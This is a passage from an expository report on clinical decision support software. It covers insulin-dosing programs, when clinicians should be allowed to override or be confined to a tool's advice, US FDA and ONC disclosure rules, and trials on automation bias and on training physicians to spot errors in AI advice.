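Morris, Orme and colleagues tested one such program, eProtocol-insulin, in *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically ill patients*. Clinicians followed between 91% and 98% of its instructions, and 42% of glucose readings were within the target range, compared with 28% under a paper protocol. In another test, with 100 adults and 48 children, clinicians accepted 11,773 of 12,645 instructions (93%), and only 0.18% of readings were 40 mg/dL or lower, a dangerously low level.

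Nurses who decline the advice usually give less insulin. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, a study of a different program in Graz and Zurich, users overruled 59 of 3,285 instructions (1.8%), and 54 of those changes lowered the dose. In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations (12%), lowering the dose 15 times. One nurse gave three units an hour when the program had recommended six. This caution makes sense because too much insulin can quickly cause seizures or a coma, while a slightly high reading can wait for the next measurement. A hospital could therefore set up the software to let a nurse lower the rate with one click but require a second nurse's agreement to raise it.

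High acceptance doesn't mean that staff trust a program. Among nurses who returned a questionnaire, 31 of 33 in Graz rated the program's efficacy favourably, compared with two of 18 in Zurich. Yet both hospitals overruled it at similarly low rates. Only 28% of the Zurich nurses replied, so the most dissatisfied may be overrepresented. Even so, some nurses seem to have followed a program they didn't think worked well.

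The kind of decision probably explains much of these results. Nurses adjust insulin many times a day in small amounts, and the next glucose reading shows within hours whether the last rate was wrong. That reading is also the most important fact in the decision, and both the nurse and the program have it. A doctor choosing an antibiotic for pneumonia decides once, may not learn for days whether the choice was right, and may have information that the software lacks.

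The figures also measure blood sugar, not survival, so they show that the programs helped staff reach a target but not whether it was the right one. In a newer randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, patients with type 2 diabetes spent 84.9% of the night in the target range when an AI system set their insulin doses and 81.6% when physicians did. The difference was not statistically significant, and no patient in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

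### Confining people to the tool's options

The strongest evidence for prohibiting overrides comes from an image-labeling experiment. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) recruited 2,751 people online to identify the objects in 1,200 distorted images. There were 16 possible answers, such as chair, dog and truck. For each image, the software displayed a prediction set, a list of answers that gets longer when the model is less certain. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any of the remaining answers.

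People working without the software were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's first answer was right 84.8% of the time. Participants did better with the strict version than with the lenient one at every list setting that gave competitive results.

Letting people choose an answer outside a list helps only those who can tell when the right answer is missing from it. With the lenient version, participants found a right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. This comparison makes the strict version look a little better than it is, because some of those wrong answers were on the list and the strict version would have allowed them too.

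Confinement also causes errors that people would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They first assume that shortening a list never makes a person miss a right answer that is still on it. Under that assumption, the rate of harm is

H = P(the person alone would be right, and the list omits the right answer)

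A hospital could estimate H from past cases in which clinicians made decisions without the tool, before limiting anyone's options. Nobody can fully verify the assumption, though, because the same person can't see a case for the first time both with and without the tool. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can check, H is only a minimum, and the true rate may be considerably higher. In the photograph data, every setting that removed any options caused some harm. When the researchers set a limit of one harmed decision in 100, the most accurate settings exceeded it.

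The earlier calculation for a ranked list shows why confinement can still raise the average. In that example, clinicians found the right option for two of the ten patients whose list omitted it. Confinement would lose those two patients. It would make up for them if clinicians who could not leave the list picked correctly for the other 90 patients slightly more often, about 77% of the time instead of 75%. In symbols, confinement gives more right decisions when

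k·(s′ − s) > (1 − k)·d

where s′ is how often confined clinicians pick the right option from a list that contains it, and k, s and d have the same meanings as before.

There is good reason to doubt that the photograph result carries over to medicine. The participants were members of the public, and the model was almost nine percentage points more accurate than they were. Each image had one right answer, whereas two or three antibiotics may suit the same patient. The participants saw the same picture as the software, so they could not have had extra information like the daughter's story about penicillin. Mislabeling a photograph also does no harm, but confining a doctor to amoxicillin could have killed the woman with pneumonia. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors.

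The result gives even less support to blocking overrides when a tool offers only one recommendation, because the clinician would then have no choice at all. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have if the software had forced them to follow it.

### Four questions for choosing the step

A doctor who rejects "Start amoxicillin" might order any of dozens of other drugs, and only a few would be dangerous. A hospital should therefore attach a hard stop to the dangerous order and not to disagreement with the tool. The block in Philadelphia followed this principle, since it applied to one pair of drugs. For each kind of order that a clinician might place against the advice, the hospital can ask four questions:

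1. **How severe is the harm if the clinician is wrong, and can anyone reverse it?** The answer gives a starting point. Silent dismissal is enough for trivial harm, and one click for harm that staff would notice and correct the next day. Serious but treatable harm calls for a stated reason, and a risk of death or permanent injury calls for a colleague's agreement.
2. **How much time is there?** If the patient could deteriorate before a colleague answers, the software should ask for a reason instead, and the colleague should review the order afterwards.
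3. **How reliable is the tool in this kind of case?** The hospital should make overriding one step easier if it has not measured this, or if its reviewers judge many such overrides appropriate. Overall accuracy isn't enough, since the sepsis tool did well on average but lost its advantage in complex cases.
4. **What can't the tool see?** If a fact missing from the record could reverse the advice, clinicians need an exception that they can use alone by stating the fact. An outright block makes sense only when no such fact is plausible.

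A rough calculation can test the result. Let m be the number of mistakes among 100 attempts to place the order, and b the share of those mistakes that a harder step would stop. If H is now the harm from one mistake and D is the average harm that the harder step does to a patient who needed the order, the harder step is worthwhile when

m·b·H > (100 − m)·D

**Doxycycline instead of amoxicillin.** One click is enough for this override. Both drugs suit most patients with mild pneumonia, so a mistaken override does little harm. The first dose shouldn't be delayed long, and the tool can't account for an unrecorded allergy. Suppose that 100 doctors try to make this change, 40 out of habit and 60 for a good reason. If requiring a pharmacist's agreement stopped half of the 40, it would prevent 20 poor choices but delay treatment for the 60 patients whose doctors had a good reason. It would be worthwhile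 only if an unnecessary course of doxycycline did more than three times as much harm as the delay, which is unlikely.

The window should also have a button that adds an allergy missing from the record. From then on, the software should hold any order for amoxicillin for this patient until a colleague agrees to it.

**An extended-spectrum antibiotic instead of amoxicillin.** Much of the harm falls on other people, through the slow spread of resistant bacteria, and is hard to reverse. But a very sick patient may need the drug within hours, and the record may not mention a resistant infection treated abroad. Requiring the clinician to state a reason is a sensible compromise. The patient gets the first dose at once, and a pharmacist reviews the choice the next day. This is slightly stricter than the INSPIRE prompt, which clinicians could override for any reason.

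Taking warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause fatal bleeding, and most patients can wait for a phone call, though not for three days. The software needs only the two drug names to detect the combination, so it will rarely miss one that is on the record, but it may not have the reason for the antibiotic. This suggests requiring a colleague's agreement to override, with an exception for *Pneumocystis* that the doctor can use alone. If 90 of 100 such orders were mistakes and this requirement stopped half of those mistakes, it would prevent 45 dangerous combinations and delay ten necessary ones. It would be worthwhile unless a delay did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a mistaken combination.

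The hospital can reduce the harm from delays by having a pharmacist on call day and night. Someone should also check a list of blocked orders every few hours, including those the doctor has abandoned. Such checks might have caught the three-day delays in the Philadelphia trial.

A few drug combinations, such as brivudine with fluorouracil, justify an outright block. Brivudine, a shingles drug sold in some European countries, stops the body from breaking down the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, and patients have died after taking both. Doctors can treat shingles with other drugs, so no patient needs this combination. The block works only if the chemotherapy is on the patient's record. If another hospital gave it and it isn't recorded, the software won't block the brivudine, so the doctor still has to ask the patient about recent cancer treatment.

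## What clinicians need to know about how the tool decides

Doctors mainly need to know that the brivudine block misses unrecorded chemotherapy. Much of what clinicians need to know about other tools is just as simple. They seldom need the mathematics, but they need to know which facts the tool uses, how well it works for patients like theirs, and how easily another fact would change its advice. How much of this they can learn depends on the kind of decision rule the tool uses.

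### Written rules, scores and learned models

A written rule is a series of if-then steps that experts usually draw from a guideline. For mild pneumonia, the rule might recommend amoxicillin if the patient has no penicillin allergy and doxycycline otherwise. A doctor understands such a rule if they can follow its steps for the patient in question. If they disagree with the recommendation, they can name the step that went wrong, such as a check that missed the patient's allergy.

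A score adds up points, and the advice changes at a threshold. CURB-65 gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. The woman in the pneumonia case has one point. If the tool adds clarithromycin at two points, and urea earns a point above 7 millimoles per litre, a urea of 7.1 instead of 6.9 would change her treatment, although no doctor could tell the difference by looking at her. Clinicians therefore need to know how close a patient is to the threshold. They also need to know what the score leaves out. CURB-65 gives no points for a low oxygen level, so if a patient's oxygen is low, the doctor has good reason to think the pneumonia is worse than the score indicates.

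Nobody can work through a learned model like the one behind the INSPIRE prompt, but a clinician can know what it predicts, which patients' data it was trained on, how often it is right about similar patients, and what people decided to do with the prediction. For example, a doctor would need no knowledge of statistics to accept an estimated 9% risk of a resistant infection, just below the 10% threshold, and still find that risk too high for a patient who would probably not survive two days on the wrong drug.

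Language models are also learned from data, but they are harder to understand in this sense. They read free text, so they have no fixed list of inputs, and their answer may change with the wording of the question. A language model will give a reason for its advice if a doctor asks. That reason may not be what produced the advice, but the doctor can still check it. If the model cites an allergy entry or a guideline passage, the doctor can see whether it exists and supports the advice.

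### Five questions from the FDA's list

Criterion 4, the last of the four legal tests that software must pass to not count as a medical device, requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by disclosing certain information in plain language, even if the software is proprietary, but they may choose another approach that achieves the same result. Under the FDA's 2026 policy, Criterion 4 also applies to tools that give a single recommendation.

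The FDA's recommendations amount to five questions that a clinician should be able to answer. The answers below are for an invented tool that displays "Start amoxicillin":

| Question | Answer | Use to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Whom is it for? | Hospital doctors treating adults who caught pneumonia outside hospital | The advice does not apply to a patient who caught pneumonia on the ward |
| Which inputs does it use? | Age, CURB-65 score, recorded allergies and current drugs | No other fact can have affected the advice |
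| What method does it follow? | The hospital's guideline, as written steps | The doctor can look up the step |
| On which patients did anyone test it? | 3,000 patients at two hospitals, hardly any with weak immune systems | Its record says little about a patient on chemotherapy |
| What is missing for this patient? | Nobody has checked her allergies since 2011 | The doctor should ask about them |

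The last answer could save the woman's life, but software can only report gaps it can detect, such as an empty field or an old date. If a nurse had ticked "no known allergies" last week without asking, the record would look complete. The doctor would then need to know that the tool takes allergies only from the record.

The FDA's example of software that recommends one antibiotic shows why the list of inputs matters. If the tool's only inputs are symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, it would not account for an allergy even if one were on the record, so it would be dangerous for a doctor to assume that every antibiotic tool checks for allergies.

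Other FDA examples show how specific the answers have to be. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label describes the tool's purpose, users and patients, but the tool fails Criterion 4 because clinicians cannot see which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report, or which variables most influenced the advice. They also cannot find out whether the developer tested the tool on separate cases, or how those cases varied in breast density and ethnicity. A tool for advanced kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines behind its advice, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing.

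Clinicians may not read a long document that covers all this, so the FDA recommends that developers put the information that matters most to the decision first and make the rest available on request. It also says that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

### What a single recommendation leaves out

When a tool gives only one recommendation, clinicians need to know more about how it decides, because they can't see which option came second or how close it was. Suppose a tool estimates each drug's chance of curing the patient without serious side effects. It gives amoxicillin 90% and doxycycline 89% for one patient, and 90% and 70% for another. In both cases, the clinician sees only "Start amoxicillin."

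Now both patients mention that amoxicillin gave them severe diarrhoea last year, which the tool didn't know. If that lowers amoxicillin's chance of success by five points, doxycycline becomes the better choice for the first patient but not for the second. In general, a new fact that lowers the top option's score by *d* should change the decision when

d > s₁ − s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the first and second options. A doctor with a ranked list at least knows which drug came second, though most lists don't show the gap either. A doctor with a single recommendation has to find out both.

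The gap between the recommended option and the next best can be very small. The sepsis tool described earlier compared death rates for twelve treatment combinations among only 100 patients. If the patients were spread evenly, each combination would have about eight, and a single death would change its rate by 12 percentage points. A clinician who sees only the recommended combination cannot tell whether it won by one death or by several.

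In *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision support tools. One complained that "the AI only shows me one road", when doctor and patient both benefit from the road the doctor knows best. This is a fair point about procedures that take skill. If two operations have nearly equal expected outcomes, the surgeon's experience with one can easily outweigh the difference, and the tool has no data on the surgeon.

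The FDA's list does not include the second-ranked option or the gap between its score and that of the recommended option. A hospital that buys a single-recommendation tool should ask that it show both, at least on request. A tool that follows a written rule may have no scores to compare, but its developer can still state which drug the guideline recommends next and what would lead to that choice.

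### The US disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

A federal rule known as HTI-1 requires many suppliers of health record software in the United States to answer most of the five questions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for such software, finalised the rule in late 2023. The disclosure requirement applies from January 2025 until December 28, 2026.

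HTI-1 calls the required facts "source attributes." ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 13 for tools that apply published evidence and 31 for predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers models that "derive relationships from training data", so even a simple score can count as predictive if its weights came from past patients. Language models probably count too, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

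The 31 attributes include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and the plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software, though it can be behind a link. These attributes describe the tool in general, so they can't show a doctor that a patient's allergy entry is 15 years old.

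HTI-5, the rule that ends the duty, came out on October 26, 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the source attributes requirement for predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification.

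According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it made the proposal. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

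A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor tools. This seems a good answer to ONC's first reason, because a doctor with a sick patient will not read 31 entries, but a pharmacist on the hospital's AI committee can read them once and summarize what the doctor needs in five lines. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), published before the final rule, argued that the government was about to make oversight "weaker, not stronger".

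Nonalgorithmic concludes that for tools outside the FDA's review, only the nondiscrimination rule will remain. This is slightly overstated, because such tools are outside the FDA's review only if clinicians can examine the basis for their advice. But the FDA's list is a recommendation, and nobody has to check a developer's answers before the product goes on sale. The blog sensibly suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. Hospitals should also save copies of the existing entries before December 28, since developers may take them down.

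### Explanations and trust

Disclosure describes the tool, while an explanation gives the reasons for one piece of advice. Many clinicians want explanations. Several of the Ghent physicians compared the software unfavourably with a colleague, whom they could ask for reasons. One expected physicians to follow advice more willingly if it came with more information, though that is an improvement only if the advice is right.

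In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations make physicians follow advice more. They gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients and asked them to estimate each patient's chance of survival with intensive care. The physicians then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own. The computer's estimates were predetermined, though the physicians believed they came from two AI systems. Both displays showed the same estimates, but one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced each estimate. Some of the factors were fictional, and the chart's values were random.

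The researchers measured how far each physician moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

The weight measures how far a physician moved from their first estimate toward the advice, where 0 means no change and 1 means complete acceptance. A physician who started at 40%, saw advice of 70% and moved to 50% had a weight of one third. The median weight was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.115). Physicians did not move at all in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice.

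Yet when the researchers asked physicians at least seven months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without, even though the explanation was a chart with random values. Memories that old are weak evidence, but they suggest that hospitals may misjudge explanations if they go by whether staff like them.

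Explanations may still be useful despite the equal weights, because a good explanation should make physicians follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these effects could cancel out in the average. If half the advice is good, physicians who move 30% of the way towards all advice have the same average weight as physicians who move 60% towards good advice and ignore the rest, but the second group makes better decisions. A random chart can't help anyone tell good advice from bad. The physicians were also under time pressure, with a median of about three minutes for the first patient and two and a half for the last.

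Genuine explanations did better in the ECG experiment by Folgado and colleagues, where they made cardiologists' readings more accurate. They may have helped because a cardiologist can compare an explanation with the tracing itself. The Vienna physicians could check a chart of factors against the patient's record, and some questioned parts of it, but they couldn't tell whether the importance shown for each factor was right.

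### An asthma tool whose reasons were out of sight

Clinicians may also reject good advice because they can't see where it came from. In *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025) studied a British tool for asthma reviews. The tool bases its recommendation on the patient's symptoms, any asthma attacks in the past year, and a breath test called FeNO, which detects inflammation in the airways. Leading clinicians wrote the decision rule as a tree of if-then steps. At first the software displayed only what to do, although a table of all the possible recommendations would have shown how the rule worked.

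The researchers interviewed 23 clinicians, mostly nurses. Sixteen tried the tool or its training material with invented patients, and seven had used it in four or five real reviews each. Three of the seven described overrides or doubts that had quite different causes:

- One nurse was told to look for other causes of a patient's symptoms. The nurse took this for generic advice that ignored the breath test, and went back to concentrating on the test result. The tool had in fact used it.
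- Another clinician rejected advice to increase a patient's medication because the patient felt well, and concluded that the test must be wrong. It may have been, but the test can reveal a risk of attacks that symptoms alone do not.
- A third did not reduce some patients' treatment as advised, because it had taken a long time to get their asthma under control and a flu season was coming during the pandemic.

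An explanation would have corrected the nurse's mistake and given the second clinician reasoning to dispute. The third clinician had information the tool lacked, and might reasonably have made the same decision even if the screen had shown every step of the rule.

Morton and colleagues then added a reason to each recommendation. In one, the reason is that the patient's symptoms seem well controlled but the breath test suggests some inflammation. They also added a box where clinicians can record why they chose something else, and put the full table of recommendations into the training. The study did not compare overrides before and after these changes, so it supports them only as a sensible response to what clinicians said. It does show that even a simple rule is not transparent to clinicians who never see it.

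### Knowledge that can count against the advice

Information about a tool is useful to clinicians if it could give them a reason to reject its advice. The list of inputs is useful because it may lack a fact the doctor has just learned. It also helps to know which groups the tool was never tested on, how close the patient was to a threshold, and which option ranked second. The size of the training data and the name of the technique are mostly unhelpful. So is a statement that the advice follows current guidelines if it appears beside every recommendation, whether or not the guideline suits the patient.

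The earlier example of 100 patients, in which the tool alone is right for 90, shows what is at stake. As before, p is how often doctors override in the six cases where only they are right, and q is how often they do so in the 16 where only the tool is right:

| Doctors | p | q | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override carelessly | 60% | 40% | 87.2 |
| The same doctors, after reassurance that halves all overrides | 30% | 20% | 88.6 |
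| Override selectively | 90% | 20% | 92.2 |
| The same doctors, after reassurance that halves all overrides | 45% | 10% | 91.1 |

Reassurance helps doctors who override carelessly but harms those who override selectively. Even if it stopped every override, the total would only reach the 90 that the tool achieves alone. To do better, doctors have to learn to tell the six cases from the 16, which requires information that can count against the advice.

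Much of it fits on the screen. For the woman with pneumonia, the tool could display:

> Start amoxicillin.
> Reason: mild pneumonia (CURB-65 score 1) and no penicillin allergy on record. Allergies last checked in 2011.
> Next choice: doxycycline.

A doctor who has just spoken to the daughter can see at once that the second half of the reason is false. A prompt from a learned model could allow the same kind of check by showing the estimated risk of a resistant infection, the 10% threshold, and a note that the model has no data on treatment abroad.

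## Training clinicians and testing whether it worked

Showing clinicians the reasons for a recommendation helps only if they check those reasons, and general AI training doesn't ensure that they do. In a 2025 trial, physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. Practice with the mistakes of a specific tool looks more promising, although most of the evidence comes from students and paid volunteers.

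### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in April 2026, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference works and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

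The researchers gave 22 of the physicians the model's recommendations unchanged and planted errors in three of the six recommendations they gave the other 22. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Three physicians then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps in each answer, without knowing which advice the participant had received.

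| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The averages also understate the harm from flawed advice, because half the cases in the second group came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 28 points lower for reasoning and 37 points lower for the first-choice diagnosis on the three cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

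The 2026 trial can't show whether AI courses work, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial with 60 participants, also included only trained physicians. The 2026 trial does show that a certificate in AI literacy is poor evidence that a clinician will notice bad advice.

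A likely reason is that doctors can't learn from a general course which of six recommendations to doubt. A doctor who doubts them all equally has to work out each case from scratch in twelve and a half minutes. Second-year medical students had similar trouble in a small pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, they worked through cases with a chatbot but did not reliably recognise when it was helping them and when it was misleading them.

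A follow-up trial tested a warning specific to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal that combined the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these additions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

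That gain is useful, but it comes from the display, not from anything the physicians had learned. The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistake. They may well detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, but if the penicillin allergy in the pneumonia case were missing from the record, they would all rate amoxicillin green.

### Letting trainees see the tool fail

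In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from seeing a tool fail than from hearing that it might. They had 24 engineering students run the simulated air supply of a spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repairs. The students could check all of this by opening the relevant readings.

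The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed during practice, missing two of ten faults. In the test that followed, it handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% and 18% overlooked it. The students who had only been warned learned to cross-check the aid after one real failure, but on a hospital ward such a failure could harm a patient.

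The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, in roughly equal shares from both groups, so the practice had made no difference here. Students who had seen the aid miss faults had learned that it might fail to report a fault, but not that it might misdiagnose one.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used the same kind of simulation to train people on wrong diagnoses, again with 24 participants. Those who had experienced such failures during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of all participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. But experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make people check more when the aid gave no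 alert. People seem to learn to guard only against the kind of failure they have experienced, so a course on the pneumonia tool would need to include both wrong recommendations and patients who get worse without an alert.

Some people follow wrong advice even after checking it. In the experiment with missed alarms, about 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people follow bad advice: they don't look at the evidence, they look but discount what contradicts the advice, or they look without taking it in. Telling doctors to check the record addresses only the first. If a doctor opens the allergy page and prescribes amoxicillin anyway, the trainer has to ask whether the doctor discounted what the page said or didn't take it in.

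Manzey also co-wrote a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results agree if "prevented" means eliminated. Training greatly reduced the problem, but 18% of the students who had seen the aid miss faults still overlooked one. A hospital therefore still needs hard stops for the few orders that could kill a patient.

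Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Senior staff therefore need the training too. The experiment also gives course designers a reason not to open with a long run of correct advice, which could build the same trust.

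Doctors can't count on learning the lesson at work. The trade publication Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which doctors kept trusting an AI system's advice about whom to treat, even when patients healed just as often without the treatment. The doctors had seen patients fail to heal, but to spot the problem they would have had to compare treated with untreated patients, which most people don't do unprompted. A doctor on a ward sees even less evidence of bad advice, because most patients with mild pneumonia recover on any reasonable antibiotic.

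### Teaching people where a tool errs

Knowing when a tool is likely to fail is more useful than knowing only that it can. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach online workers when an AI system would fail. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let the AI answer for them. The researchers had built the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

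In each of nine lessons, the worker answered a question, learned whether they and the AI had been right, looked at two related questions that showed how far the lesson applied, and wrote a rule, for example that the AI is bad at questions about soccer. In the test, workers had to decide, without seeing the AI's answer, whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people". Workers with the right rules scored 62.8 on a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The higher-scoring group may just have been more attentive, and even they often failed to follow their own rules. Overall, the taught workers scored about the same as untaught workers, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer.

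In a later experiment, reported in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the researchers supplied the rules. Software searched for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI system when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when they should have used it, and a language model described each group in plain words. Participants tried a case from each group, saw whether they and the AI had been right, and read the group's description and advice. They later repeated the cases they had got wrong.

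Participants had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time. People working with the AI were right 77.2% of the time without teaching and 82.6% with teaching (p = 0.042). A group that practised with feedback but without the descriptions reached 80.4%, not significantly better than the untaught group. On-screen reminders did not help people who had already taken the lessons, and slowed them down.

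The same method failed on multiple-choice exam questions, where taught and untaught people both scored about 75%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI scored 20 points higher than people working alone, and because its explanations often included signs of uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful. Lessons of this kind may help most when the person and the tool are about equally good and make different mistakes. An experienced doctor and an antibiotic tool could easily fit that description, but the participants were members of the public, and clinicians may learn differently.

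### A course for one tool

These findings suggest a course about the tool that clinicians will actually use, with most of the time spent on cases. For the pneumonia tool, it could have six parts:

1. **Purpose and rule.** Trainees learn whom the tool is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its advice. They then answer questions that make them apply this, such as whether the tool would know about an allergy mentioned only in an old letter.
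2. **Known failures.** The trainer describes the groups of patients for whom the tool does badly, in terms that a doctor can recognise at the bedside. "Patients whose allergies nobody has checked for years" is more useful than "records with incomplete data".
3. **Deciding first.** For each practice case, trainees commit to a treatment before the advice appears.
4. **Planted errors.** Some of the advice is wrong, from the first few cases onwards. After each case, trainees learn whether they and the tool were right, and what could have told them so.
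5. **Overriding and recording why.** Trainees reject the advice in the real software, write a reason that another doctor could check, and practise reaching the pharmacist who can release a hard stop.
6. **A refresher after each update.** Trainees repeat the cases in which the new version's advice differs from the old.

The third part has support from experiments with clinicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, physicians who saw an AI system's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Doctors who decide first still seem willing to change their minds. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), participants diagnosed eye diseases and then saw an AI system's answers. When its top answer contradicted theirs, trainees changed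 75.4% of their diagnoses and experts changed 42.6%. Of all the changes, 70.4% corrected a wrong diagnosis and 6.3% replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

The planted errors should be as persuasive as real ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. When the model was right and the physician wrong, a supporting citation raised the share who took the advice from 34% to 77%. When the physician was right and the model wrong, a citation cut the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%. Physicians evidently took the citation itself as a sign that the answer was correct. A course should therefore include wrong advice with a genuine reference, so that trainees get used to opening the reference and checking whether it applies to the patient.

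The fifth part could use the woman with pneumonia as a practice case, with the trainer playing the daughter. The trainee would have to ask about allergies, reject amoxicillin, find doxycycline and enter the allergy. A trainee who writes "clinical judgement" as the reason would have to try again.

The refresher matters because clinicians learn how a particular version behaves. Mozannar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people have to update their understanding of an AI system whenever the system changes. If an update lets the pneumonia tool read old letters, doctors who have learned to distrust it on allergies will waste time rechecking them. If the update makes the tool worse for patients with kidney disease, doctors will trust it too much for those patients. A developer could run both versions on the same past cases and send the hospital the ones where the advice changed. Spending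 ten minutes on these cases would probably teach clinicians more than repeating the whole course.

### What changes for a ranked list

With a ranked list, clinicians also have to judge how much weight to give the order. In the earlier example of two patients, amoxicillin scores one point more than doxycycline for one and 20 points more for the other. A trainer can ask for which patient a history of severe diarrhoea on amoxicillin should change the choice.

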